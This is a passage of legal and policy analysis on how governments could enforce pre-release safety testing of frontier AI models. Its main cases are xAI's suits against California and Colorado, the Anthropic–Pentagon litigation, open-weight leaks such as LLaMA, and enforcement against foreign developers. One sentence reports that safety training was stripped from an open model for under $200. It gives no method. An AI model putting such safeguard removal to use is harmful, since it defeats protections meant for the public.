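Scholars disagree more about whether the First Amendment protects the text a model produces. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Peter Salib argued that an output isn't the developer's speech, because nobody at the company knows or intends what the model will say. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson concluded that outputs are protected, mainly because users have their own rights to receive information and to use a model to create speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, but the case was at an early stage and the company could raise the point again with better evidence.

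A developer has a better claim if it deliberately gives the model a point of view. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) described how Anthropic trains its model Claude to follow a "constitution" of principles and values. *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), an essay by a law professor, suggested that such models are in a sense "built out of expression", but took no position on whether a claim based on that would succeed. Salib's objection still has force, because choosing a model's principles is different from choosing its answer to a question about explosives.

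**Access through a server.** If D only hosts the model, it publishes no code, so it would have to rely on the model's outputs and its users' rights. *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is a bad precedent for D. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, although 170 million Americans used the app to speak and listen. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and accepted the government's concern about Chinese access to users' data. Unlike TikTok, D has no foreign owner, but a three-week wait for tests is a much smaller burden than a ban.

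### Compelled disclosure and trade secrets

AI laws also require developers to publish information or hand it over. The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, so a refusing developer would argue that the government can't make it write about its own models without a very good reason. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without paying for it. Trade secrets count as property, and publishing one destroys its value.

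xAI made both arguments against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. In its complaint it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It added a claim under the Fourteenth Amendment, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* notes. xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and asked for a preliminary injunction on 16 January, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

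In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for a preliminary injunction against California's training data disclosure law. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but it needed to show that it was likely to win. Bernal criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The law firm Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that Bernal did not rule the law constitutional. A developer with a real secret could do better by describing it to the judge in a sealed filing and explaining how the required summary would reveal it.

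xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. On 15 July California told the court that the law regulates only commercial speech, because it gives consumers facts that help them choose between products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). If the judges agree, California should have a fairly easy case, since the Supreme Court has let governments require sellers to disclose plain facts about what they sell since 1985. A week later Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and civil-society groups filed a brief supporting the state. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026) summarised supporters' argument that xAI had already complied without apparent harm to its business. This weakens the claim that disclosure destroys trade secrets, though a company could comply with a vague summary that reveals very little.

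The Ninth Circuit has been tougher on laws that make companies give opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess how their services might harm children and plan to reduce the risks. The court objected that the law made companies express views on a controversial subject, even though the assessments went to the state, not the public. D could cite this decision to challenge a duty to assess how its model might cause a catastrophe. The state would answer that a developer's test results are facts about its product. By that reasoning, a law could safely require D to report how often its model completed a set of hacking tasks, but D would have a stronger objection to having to write an essay on whether the model is safe for society.

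D might also cite an April 2026 Supreme Court decision on information demands. *Justices Rule NJ Info Demand Chilled Anti-Abortion Speech* (Baranauckas, 2026) reports that the justices unanimously revived an anti-abortion group's challenge to a New Jersey subpoena for years of donor records. Donors may stop giving to a cause if they fear exposure, so an AI regulator shouldn't ask who funds D's lobbying groups unless it needs to know. Demanding cyberattack test results raises no similar problem.

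The main precedent on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). To register its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data, some of which the agency could disclose. The Supreme Court agreed that the data were Monsanto's property. But it held that a company had no claim if it knew the rules when it submitted data in return for permission to sell a pesticide. Monsanto could have a claim only over data it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality. Even then, it could sue for compensation but could not block the law.

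D would cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court held that raisin growers didn't give up their property rights just by selling raisins. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous pesticides. The parties would dispute which case fits a frontier model, but a model that could help with biological weapons seems closer to the pesticides. D's claim is also weaker against testing than against publication, because a secret that D shows only to a government tester under confidentiality rules remains secret.

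### Vague rules and favoured viewpoints

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits, or if its standards are so loose that officials can enforce it as they please. The government also may not favour one viewpoint over another. xAI raised both objections in April 2026, when it sued Colorado over a 2024 law on "algorithmic discrimination".

From 30 June, Colorado's SB 24-205 would have required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI made six constitutional claims and argued that developing an AI model is expressive. On that premise, Colorado was telling xAI what its models could say. HR Dive lists claims under the First Amendment, the commerce clause, and the due process and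 equal protection clauses. The Justice Department then joined the case on xAI's side. It objected that the law made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. This exemption made the law easier to attack as biased than, for example, a law about cyberattacks.

No judge had to decide these constitutional questions in April. Cole reported in *Trump's DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had agreed not to enforce the law for the time being. Weiser did not concede that the law was unconstitutional. On 27 April the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the deadlines in the case and told xAI to request a preliminary injunction within 28 days after the state adopted either final rules or a replacement law. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's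 xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the state may not investigate or penalise alleged violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

A replacement bill, SB 26-189, drops the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and moves the start date to January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). Legislators were already considering changes before the order. Still, other developers will have noticed that xAI got enforcement halted within weeks without winning any constitutional argument.

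On the merits, vagueness is usually a weak defence for a business. In the case over New Jersey's 3D-printing law, Defense Distributed complained that nobody could know which files "may be used" to program a printer to make a gun. Krause replied that this was a question of fact, and that difficulty in proving a fact does not make a law vague. The same answer would help defend S. 5061, which covers a model that "could be modified to exhibit" dangerous capabilities. But the New Jersey law covered a narrow class of files, and there are many more ways to modify a model.

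A developer's claim of viewpoint discrimination would depend on what the testers look for. The claim would be stronger against a test of whether a model is politically balanced than against a test of whether it can find software vulnerabilities, which has no obvious political side. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to achieve its own idea of balance.

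### Retaliation and selective enforcement

Even if the testing duty is valid, officials might enforce it for an unlawful reason. D would say that the government acted against it for publicly criticising the government. Courts disagreed in 2026 about whether Anthropic had proved such a claim against the Pentagon.

The Pentagon had demanded a contract allowing it to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said so publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. In March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes,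 and Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial motivating factor in the government's actions, so the government had to show that it would have acted the same way without that speech, and it failed to do so. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised the product and gave the company a security clearance. The memo justifying the designation said the risk had increased partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, just after the formal designation, a senior official emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote that "we are very close here", which Lin thought nobody would write to a suspected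 saboteur.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but found no causal connection between the two. He noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon had given it a $200 million contract in July 2025, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The Pentagon acted only when the company finally refused the contract term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the speech claim. She wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal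 appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The decisions conflict less than their results suggest. Lin considered the designation, a government-wide ban, and an order that contractors cut even non-military ties with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit considered only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. But the judges interpreted the same week of events differently, and Lin had better evidence of motive because she had the Pentagon's own memo. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according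 to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

Developer D would probably lose a retaliation claim in either court if the regulator's file covered only the missed evaluation, because D's open refusal would be a good reason to act whatever D had said in public. D could win if officials wrote angry posts about its politics, or if they took no action against a friendlier company that had also refused. The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic raised a similar suspicion of unequal treatment.

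*Wayte v. United States* (1985) shows how hard selective enforcement is to prove. David Wayte refused to register for the military draft and wrote to officials to say so. Hundreds of thousands of other young men had failed to register, but at first the government prosecuted only those it knew about, mostly because they had reported themselves or been reported by others. The Supreme Court upheld this policy because Wayte hadn't shown that the government prosecuted him *because of* his protest. D's letter of refusal would similarly explain why the regulator pursued D before a competitor that had quietly skipped its tests.

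The two courts also differed on notice. Lin held that the government had shown no urgency and so should have heard Anthropic before acting. The D.C. Circuit thought prompt notice and a chance to respond were enough under a statute that lets officials delay notice in urgent cases. If the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order to D without warning, the government's main defence to a due-process claim would therefore be the written determination that section 8 requires.

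### Blocking the duty or delaying it

These defences would save D's launch date only if D won quickly. xAI waited about seven weeks from its motion to a decision, and California's law was in force throughout. Courts are also reluctant to strike down a whole law. In *Moody* the Supreme Court required challengers to show that a law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A testing duty that applies to hosted models and corporate sales would have many lawful applications, so D would do better to challenge the duty only as applied to its own open-weight release.

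| Defence | Most it could do to a testing duty | How drafting can narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior restraint | Block approval before an open-weight release, and perhaps before any release | Set a short deadline, let the release go ahead if it passes, and make the government go to court to extend it |
| Compelled speech | Block a duty to publish opinions about risk, but probably not the testing | Require facts and test results, and separate what goes to the regulator from what D must publish |
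| Trade secrets | Win compensation, or delay publication of particular secrets | Keep material confidential, limit who sees it, and let D sue over leaks |
| Vagueness | Delay enforcement against borderline models | Use a measurable threshold and let developers ask for a ruling in advance |
| Viewpoint discrimination | Block a test that favours particular opinions | Test only for listed dangers, such as help with cyberattacks |
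| Retaliation or selective enforcement | Cancel one order or lawsuit, but leave the duty in place | Require written reasons and the same treatment for similar refusals |

Letting a release go ahead after a deadline would help with the *Freedman* problem, but it would also let a developer benefit from stalling, as drug companies could before 1962. Congress could address this by pausing the deadline while the developer withholds the model. The developer would then be waiting because of its own refusal, and a court should be less sympathetic to a claim that the government was silencing it.

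Congress should also state that the duties are severable, so that if a court blocked the approval requirement for open weights, the duty to submit models for confidential testing would survive. Otherwise D might use its strongest argument, which is about publishing weights, to escape a testing duty that is plainly lawful for a hosted service.

### European law

D's defences would be weaker in the European Union. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression, business and property, but generally allows proportionate limits on them. European human-rights law also has a weaker presumption against prior restraints than American law. In a 1991 case about *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former British intelligence officer, the European Court of Human Rights said that prior restraints need the most careful scrutiny but are not always forbidden. It accepted the early injunctions against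 British newspapers, and found a violation only for the period after the book had come out in the United States.

European judges have also rejected general claims of secrecy. In 2020 the Court of Justice let the EU's medicines agency release a clinical trial report despite objections from the drug's manufacturer, PTC Therapeutics, because the company hadn't explained specifically how releasing each passage would harm it. D would have to be similarly specific, and the AI Act already requires the European Commission to protect trade secrets that it obtains. D's best argument in Europe would be that a particular measure was disproportionate, for example that the Commission had banned a release when a few weeks' delay would have been enough.

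## Open weights, foreign developers and the companies they depend on

Suppose the courts move too slowly and Developer D releases its model on day 10 without an evaluation. The government's remaining options depend mainly on whether D kept the weights on its own servers or published them.

### The last moment for each remedy

If D hosts the model, every answer comes from machines that D controls, so D can switch it off within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. A late order would stop further use but wouldn't undo what had already happened. By day 12, users may have found software flaws with the model's help, and competitors may have collected millions of its answers to train their own models.

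Published weights spread about as fast as the files download. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a Chinese law firm's monthly AI digest, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and that it was then the largest open model in the world. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, would fill about 1.4 terabytes, which takes around three hours to download over a one-gigabit connection and less than 20 minutes over a ten-gigabit one. If D's model is a similar size, strangers will have complete copies within hours of its release.

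Meta couldn't stop the weights of its LLaMA model from spreading in 2023, even though it had offered them only to approved researchers. It started sharing them on 24 February, and on 3 March somebody posted them as a torrent, which users download from one another instead of from a central server. Meta sent takedown requests, but the copies kept spreading. About a week after the leak, a programmer had a small version of the model running on a laptop.

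Safeguards are also easy to remove once a model's weights are published. Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had removed the safety training from one of Meta's later open models for less than $200. An order requiring D to add safeguards is therefore useful at any time for a hosted model, but only before release for an open-weight one.

| Remedy | If D hosts the model | If D publishes the weights |
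|---|---|---|
| Emergency order or injunction | Prevents all use before day 10, and ends D's service after it | Works until the files are public |
| Order to add safeguards | Works at any time | Works until the files are public |
| Takedown at hosting sites | Unnecessary | Most useful in the first minutes; later it makes copies harder to find |
| Cutting off rented servers | Works while D depends on them | Works at any time, but only against people who need rented servers |
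| Daily fines for contempt | Work until D switches the model off | Can stop D distributing the files, but not bring back copies |
| Penalty for the violation | Normally available for five years | Normally available for five years |

After an open-weight release, the government's most useful order may be one for information. If D has to hand over its own test results, software companies can learn which weaknesses the model is good at finding and repair those first.

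D might also launch a hosted model and publish the weights a month later. Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, "releasing a model weight" can count as a substantial modification that requires a new disclosure, but the bill sets no waiting period. Congress could require developers to host a model for, say, 60 days before publishing its weights. Testers would then see how people misused the model while the developer could still withdraw it. However, researchers and small companies would also have to wait for the weights, and developers abroad might not follow the rule.

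### comma.ai's driving kit

In 2016, George Hotz's start-up comma.ai got around a safety regulator by giving its product away. The company had planned to sell the comma one, a $999 kit that would control the steering, accelerator and brakes of certain Hondas and Acuras. The kit needed no approval, because American makers of cars and car parts certify their own products as meeting federal standards.

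On 20 October, comma.ai defended the kit on its blog, where it later published *The Android of Self Driving Cars* (2016). It argued that the kit only improved on features the cars already had, so it should be legal wherever Honda's own system was. Drivers still had to pay attention and could take back control by pressing a pedal.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) replied a week later in a letter that *The delicate balance between brilliance, safety and arrogance* (Tobe, 2016) quotes. The agency classed the kit as motor vehicle equipment and comma.ai as a manufacturer subject to federal safety law. It "strongly encouraged" the company to delay sales until it could ensure that the kit was safe. *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit* (Crowe, 2016) reports that NHTSA also thought it highly likely that some drivers would use the kit in ways it wasn't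 meant for.

A special order came with the letter, demanding sworn answers to 15 requests by 10 November. If comma.ai didn't answer, it faced fines of up to $21,000 a day, a lawsuit, or both. *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (Tatarevic, 2016) goes through the whole list. NHTSA wanted the installation instructions. It also asked which roads, speeds and weather the kit was safe in, what tests supported those claims, and what would happen if somebody plugged it into an unsupported car. Tatarevic thought the company could have answered in a day. That seems optimistic for the requests about testing, unless comma.ai had already done the tests.

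Hotz cancelled the product the next day, complaining on Twitter that the agency had opened with threats. The fines were for failing to answer, not for selling the kit. Fortune (2016) reported that NHTSA could have prohibited sales only if it found the kit defective.

On 30 November, about a month later, comma.ai published its driving software, openpilot, and plans for a device to run it. It had redesigned parts of the device to make it easier for hobbyists to build. Within half a day, people were working on versions for older Teslas and the Ford Fusion, according to *This Famous iPhone Hacker Is Releasing His Self-Driving Software Into the Wild* (Korosec, 2016). NHTSA declined to comment. Hotz said the company was no longer selling a product and that putting plans online was "a whole lot more like free speech" (Webber, 2016, *American start-up Comma.ai releases open-source autonomous driving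 kit*).

Hotz also had a simpler argument than the First Amendment. The safety statute regulates companies that make, import or sell equipment, and much less clearly covers someone who publishes instructions. The federal ban on disabling a car's safety features applies to manufacturers, dealers and repair shops, but not to owners who work on their cars themselves.

Within a day of NHTSA threatening fines, comma.ai cancelled its product instead of supplying the safety information the agency wanted. NHTSA had not asked it to keep the product off the market. Publishing openpilot limited the number of users at first, because each one needed a compatible car and the patience to build the device. *This Man Wants To Open Source Your Car* (Zaleski, 2017) reports that Hotz put the number at 73 drivers nine months later. By 2025 openpilot had more than 10,000 users and supported over 325 car models,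 and comma.ai was selling a ready-made device to run it.

The case is weaker evidence about orders against publication, because NHTSA never issued one. Comma.ai broke no approval rule, and no court considered whether the agency could have stopped the free release. The lesson for drafting an AI statute is that a duty that applies only to "selling" a model would let D escape it by giving the model away. S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill, avoids this by counting an open-source release as deployment.

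D's weights would also be easier to use than comma.ai's plans, since they are the finished product. But running 1.4 terabytes of weights takes a server with several of the most expensive AI chips, so most users would depend on a company that has one.

### Who else must obey an order

Under Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them, but only those who have actual notice of it. A developer therefore couldn't get round an injunction by asking a friendly university to upload the weights. But Judge Learned Hand explained in 1930 that a court can't bind people who act independently, however broadly it words its order.

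Two cases suggest when a court order against someone else would also bind an internet company. In 2015, record companies had a court order against the unknown operators of a pirate music site. Cloudflare, which helped users' browsers reach the site, argued that its service was automatic and that the site would survive without it. The judge held that Cloudflare was in active concert with the operators because it knew about the order and kept helping them. In 2010, an appeals court declined to enforce an injunction against a complaints website that had left defamatory posts online. The users had written the posts before the injunction, and the website had done nothing since to help them.

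A hosting site that had D's files before the order would rely on the 2010 case. The government would answer that the site is not inactive, because it sends out a new copy with each download. The government's argument is stronger while D still controls the page. If a user with no connection to D has uploaded another copy, the site isn't helping D by hosting it.

Section 8(d)(2) of the FRONTIER Act follows Rule 65 closely but omits the word "active". A small hosting company bound by the section would face the same maximum daily penalty as D. But the Secretary of Commerce can restrict only a *frontier developer's* conduct, so the section does not cover a company that downloads D's weights and sells access to them unless that company acts with D.

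S. 2938 applies a little more broadly, because its definition of a developer includes a person who "owns" an advanced system. Prosecutors could argue that this includes anyone with a copy, but a licence to copy a file doesn't normally make someone its owner. Congress would have to give independent hosts their own duties to cover them reliably.

### Cloud providers, hosting sites, app stores and payment firms

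Cloud providers can restrict the use of large open models more effectively than small ones, because few people own the hardware to run a large one. They can also act quickly. In January 2021 Amazon decided on its own, without an order from a regulator, to stop hosting the social network Parler, which then stayed offline for about five weeks.

It is harder for a cloud company to identify which customer is running D's model, because it knows who rents its servers but usually not which models they run. It could search customers' files for D's weights, but this would seriously intrude on their privacy, and light fine-tuning would change the files enough to defeat a simple comparison. If it closed D's whole account instead, hospitals and businesses that used D's older models would lose them too. An order should therefore name the model rather than the account. D may also own its data centres,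 in which case cloud providers could not help enforce the order.

*Hosting sites* such as Hugging Face can easily remove a named model, since the page is public and normally identifies the uploader. They usually make mistakes by trusting whoever complains. In October 2020, for example, GitHub took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a copyright complaint from the record industry. It restored the program about three weeks later, after deciding the complaint was wrong. American hosts would also cite the liability shield that protected eBay in the pesticide case, so Congress would have to make an exception.

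*App stores* are few and easy to supervise. The 2024 law against TikTok set penalties for app stores and hosting companies of up to $5,000 for each American user, a theoretical total of $850 billion. Apple and Google removed the app on the night the ban began. But a store can't delete a model from a website, and it may not know which of its thousands of chatbot apps rely on a banned model, so if it guesses, it will remove lawful apps.

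*Payment firms* can cut off a developer's income but cannot stop people from downloading free weights. In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks after it published US diplomatic cables, although no court had found it guilty of anything. WikiLeaks said it lost 95% of its revenue, but it kept publishing. In 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Visa's local partner to resume payments.

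All four kinds of company have an incentive to remove too much, because a provider earns little from any one customer but may face an enormous fine for keeping one it should have cut off. A law could reduce excessive removal if the duty began only when an official order named the model, and if the law protected companies that obey in good faith and gave the people they cut off a quick appeal.

### China's registration rule

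China already enforces a pre-release duty largely through the companies that AI developers depend on. Under measures in force since August 2023, a generative AI service for the public needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration if it could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators apply this requirement to ordinary chatbots.

According to the Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the provincial cyberspace office passes applications to the national office, which publishes each successful service with a filing number. An app that only calls a model already on the list goes through a separate registration. The measures call the process a filing, but it works much like premarket approval because a service can't lawfully open to the public without completing it.

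A Western safety regulator would learn little about catastrophic risk from the assessment. Developers test their own services against a technical standard, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions. At least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Much of the standard concerns political content, discrimination and privacy. The measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China.

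By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had completed China's national filing and local offices had registered 435 apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). More than half of the filings were made that year. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) added 48 filings and 46 registrations for January and February, and Digital Policy Alert counted another 72 and 49 for March and April, bringing the totals to 868 services and 530 apps.

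Foreign companies also file if they want access to the market enough. Merits & Tree reported that on 15 July 2026 the regulator announced that seven AI services that run on phones, including Apple's and Samsung's, had completed the filing process. Apple had launched its service in the United States in October 2024, so Chinese customers waited at least 20 months longer, although the filing may not have been the only cause.

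Chinese authorities remove unregistered AI services in campaigns. In spring 2025, Shanghai's regulator told platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili to take down unregistered AI services and other violations, and about 2,700 AI agents were removed, according to TechNode (2025). A national campaign began in April 2026, with failure to file among its first targets. By early July, the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents and removed nine open-source datasets, according to MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026). The OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) recorded a further round by September, in which the authorities removed or penalised 2,400 apps.

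These totals are the government's own, and they combine unregistered services with fake videos, poor labelling and other offences, so it is unclear from them how many services the authorities removed for failing to file. Most of the targets were probably small, so the campaigns are poor evidence of what would happen if a leading Chinese developer refused to comply.

The public list is the part of China's system that other countries could most easily copy. During the 2026 campaign, Huawei's app store added a check for filing numbers. A store that only has to look up a number doesn't have to judge whether a model is safe, which removes much of the guesswork that leads intermediaries to make mistakes. But a government can also use such a list to keep out chatbots because it dislikes the opinions in their answers, as China's government does.

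### Fining a company that stays abroad

A foreign developer can be subject to a law and still be almost impossible to punish. The regulator needs jurisdiction over the company, a valid way to deliver legal documents to it (*service*), and assets to seize if the company doesn't pay a fine.

Establishing jurisdiction over foreign developers is usually the easy part. EU privacy law applies to companies based anywhere if they offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. The FRONTIER Act covers developers operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which would include a Chinese company selling model access to Americans.

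Service can take longer than D's ten days. An emergency order takes effect "upon service on the frontier developer", but section 8 doesn't specify how to serve a developer abroad. Under an international convention, American plaintiffs serving court papers in China must go through its Ministry of Justice. This often takes many months, and China may refuse if it thinks service would harm its sovereignty or security. Congress could require each foreign developer to name an agent in the United States, as it already does for foreign carmakers. The EU AI Act has a similar rule for developers of general-purpose models, with an exception for open-source models that pose no systemic risk.

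European regulators failed to collect their fines from Clearview AI, a New York company that copied billions of photographs from the internet, without asking the people in them, to build a face-recognition service for police forces. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company hadn't complied, and the Netherlands announced a fine of €30.5 million in September 2024. The fines total more than €95 million.

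Clearview had no office in the EU and said it had no customers there. It called the Dutch decision unenforceable, with some reason, because American courts don't normally collect other countries' fines. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb said European authorities had still found no way to enforce their fines and bans, and filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, who might then risk arrest if they travelled to Europe. The Dutch regulator had already said it was examining whether it could hold the directors personally liable.

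In Britain, the obstacle was jurisdiction. The regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal cancelled the fine the next year because the company served only foreign police and security agencies. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that the law did apply and sent the case back, so more than three years after issuing the fine, the regulator had still not collected any money.

American courts had more success because Clearview, whose staff and bank accounts were in the United States, couldn't ignore them. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under Illinois privacy law by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. In 2025 a judge approved another settlement that gave the people in the photographs a claim to 23% of the company's value.

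D is much more exposed in Europe than Clearview was, because it has customers and probably subsidiaries there. It could withdraw from the EU to avoid a fine, but it would lose its revenue from those customers.

### Italy and DeepSeek

Italy had little to seize from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model became popular around the world in January 2025. On 28 January the Italian data-protection authority gave the company 20 days to explain what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek answered that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to immediately stop processing Italian users' data.

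DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the day before, but people who had installed it still had it, and journalists found that the website still worked. R1's weights were also public, and Microsoft had started offering the model on its own cloud on 29 January. That didn't matter much to a privacy regulator, since Microsoft's customers weren't sending their data to DeepSeek, but the same measures would have achieved almost nothing for a safety regulator worried about what the model could do.

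Italy's 2023 dispute with OpenAI provides better evidence on blocking. After an order from the same authority, OpenAI cut off ChatGPT users in Italy for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools for bypassing the block rose sharply. Skilled users, who are also the most likely to misuse a dangerous model, adapted within a week. The study is weaker evidence about casual users, many of whom may have given up.

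Blocking can also cut off lawful services. In October 2024, Italy's automatic system for blocking pirated football broadcasts cut off access to Google Drive for several hours.

A partial block can still get a developer to cooperate. After South Korea stopped new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025, the company appointed a local representative and changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in late April. In Italy, a separate consumer-protection case ended in January 2026. Within a year of denying that it operated in the country, DeepSeek had made binding commitments to an Italian regulator to warn users more clearly that its chatbot can invent facts. Adding a warning is a small concession, however, and the same pressure might not persuade a developer to give up a launch.

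### Open models from China

Most of the leading open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, whose staff, servers and money are largely outside American and European reach. Kimi K3 came close to the best closed models in tests, according to Merits & Tree. The same digest reports more than 38 million downloads of MiniCPM, a family of much smaller models from the Chinese start-up ModelBest. No regulator could realistically trace the copies.

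If the FRONTIER Act were in force and Moonshot refused an assessment, the Attorney General would struggle to enforce the Act. The start-up may earn too little revenue to be required to retain an IVO. If Moonshot did owe a penalty, a Chinese court would be very unlikely to collect it for the US government. An emergency order could bar Moonshot from offering its model to Americans, but independent American companies could keep hosting the published weights.

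The US government has a stronger tool in its rules on technology from "foreign adversaries", which include China and Russia. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used them to ban antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company. New sales had to stop in July and updates in September, and American resellers faced penalties if they kept selling it. Kaspersky closed its US business. Commerce could similarly bar American cloud companies from offering a Chinese model. But a ban would have less effect on copies people had already downloaded, because a model keeps working without the updates that antivirus software needs.

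Such a ban would also apply only to people under American jurisdiction. A criminal group, or an ordinary business in Brazil, could run the same files on a server in Singapore.

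## When the government does not enforce

Emergency orders, injunctions and fines all depend on an official deciding to use them. If Developer D released its model without an evaluation and the government did nothing, someone else would have to make the government act, or act in its place. American courts rarely force the government to act in such cases.

### Heckler v. Chaney

In the early 1980s, prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the FDA to act against the states' use of the drugs. The agency had approved the drugs for medical purposes but not for executions, and the prisoners argued that untrained staff might cause a slow and painful death. The FDA declined to act. An appeals court found the refusal irrational, but all nine justices of the Supreme Court sided with the agency.

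In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges must presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned for the majority that an agency must consider whether it would win, whether it has the resources for the case and whether other violations matter more, and that it knows more about these questions than a judge does. He added that an agency that does nothing isn't using its power against anyone's liberty or property. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but rejected the presumption. He would have let courts review such refusals while deferring to an agency that was choosing how to spend limited resources.

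The drug law's flat ban on selling unapproved drugs didn't help the prisoners, because the Court found it "simply irrelevant" to whether the FDA had to bring a case. A similar ban on unevaluated models would make D's violation easy to prove, but it would not give anyone a right to make the government bring a case. Courts have applied the presumption to nuclear safety too. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, an appeals court dismissed a challenge to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's refusal to act because neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the commission's own rules gave judges a standard to apply.

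The Court left open whether judges could review an agency's refusal to enforce if the agency refused solely because it believed it had no jurisdiction, or if it adopted a general policy so extreme that it had abdicated its duties. The first exception could matter in a dispute over whether the requirements cover a model. If the Commerce Department declined to act against D only because it agreed that D's model fell below the computing threshold, a court might review that conclusion. A cautious official would avoid this review by adding that the department had more urgent cases.

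### Wording that would make enforcement compulsory

Congress can override the presumption by telling an agency when it must act. The Court's example was a law on union elections, under which the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a union member's complaint and "shall" sue if there is probable cause to believe a violation occurred. In 1975 the Court had allowed a member to challenge the Secretary's refusal to sue.

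Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce "may" issue an emergency order and the Attorney General "may" sue, but the Act does not require either to do so. A mandatory version could require the Secretary to suspend any frontier model within five days of learning that its developer released it without a required evaluation.

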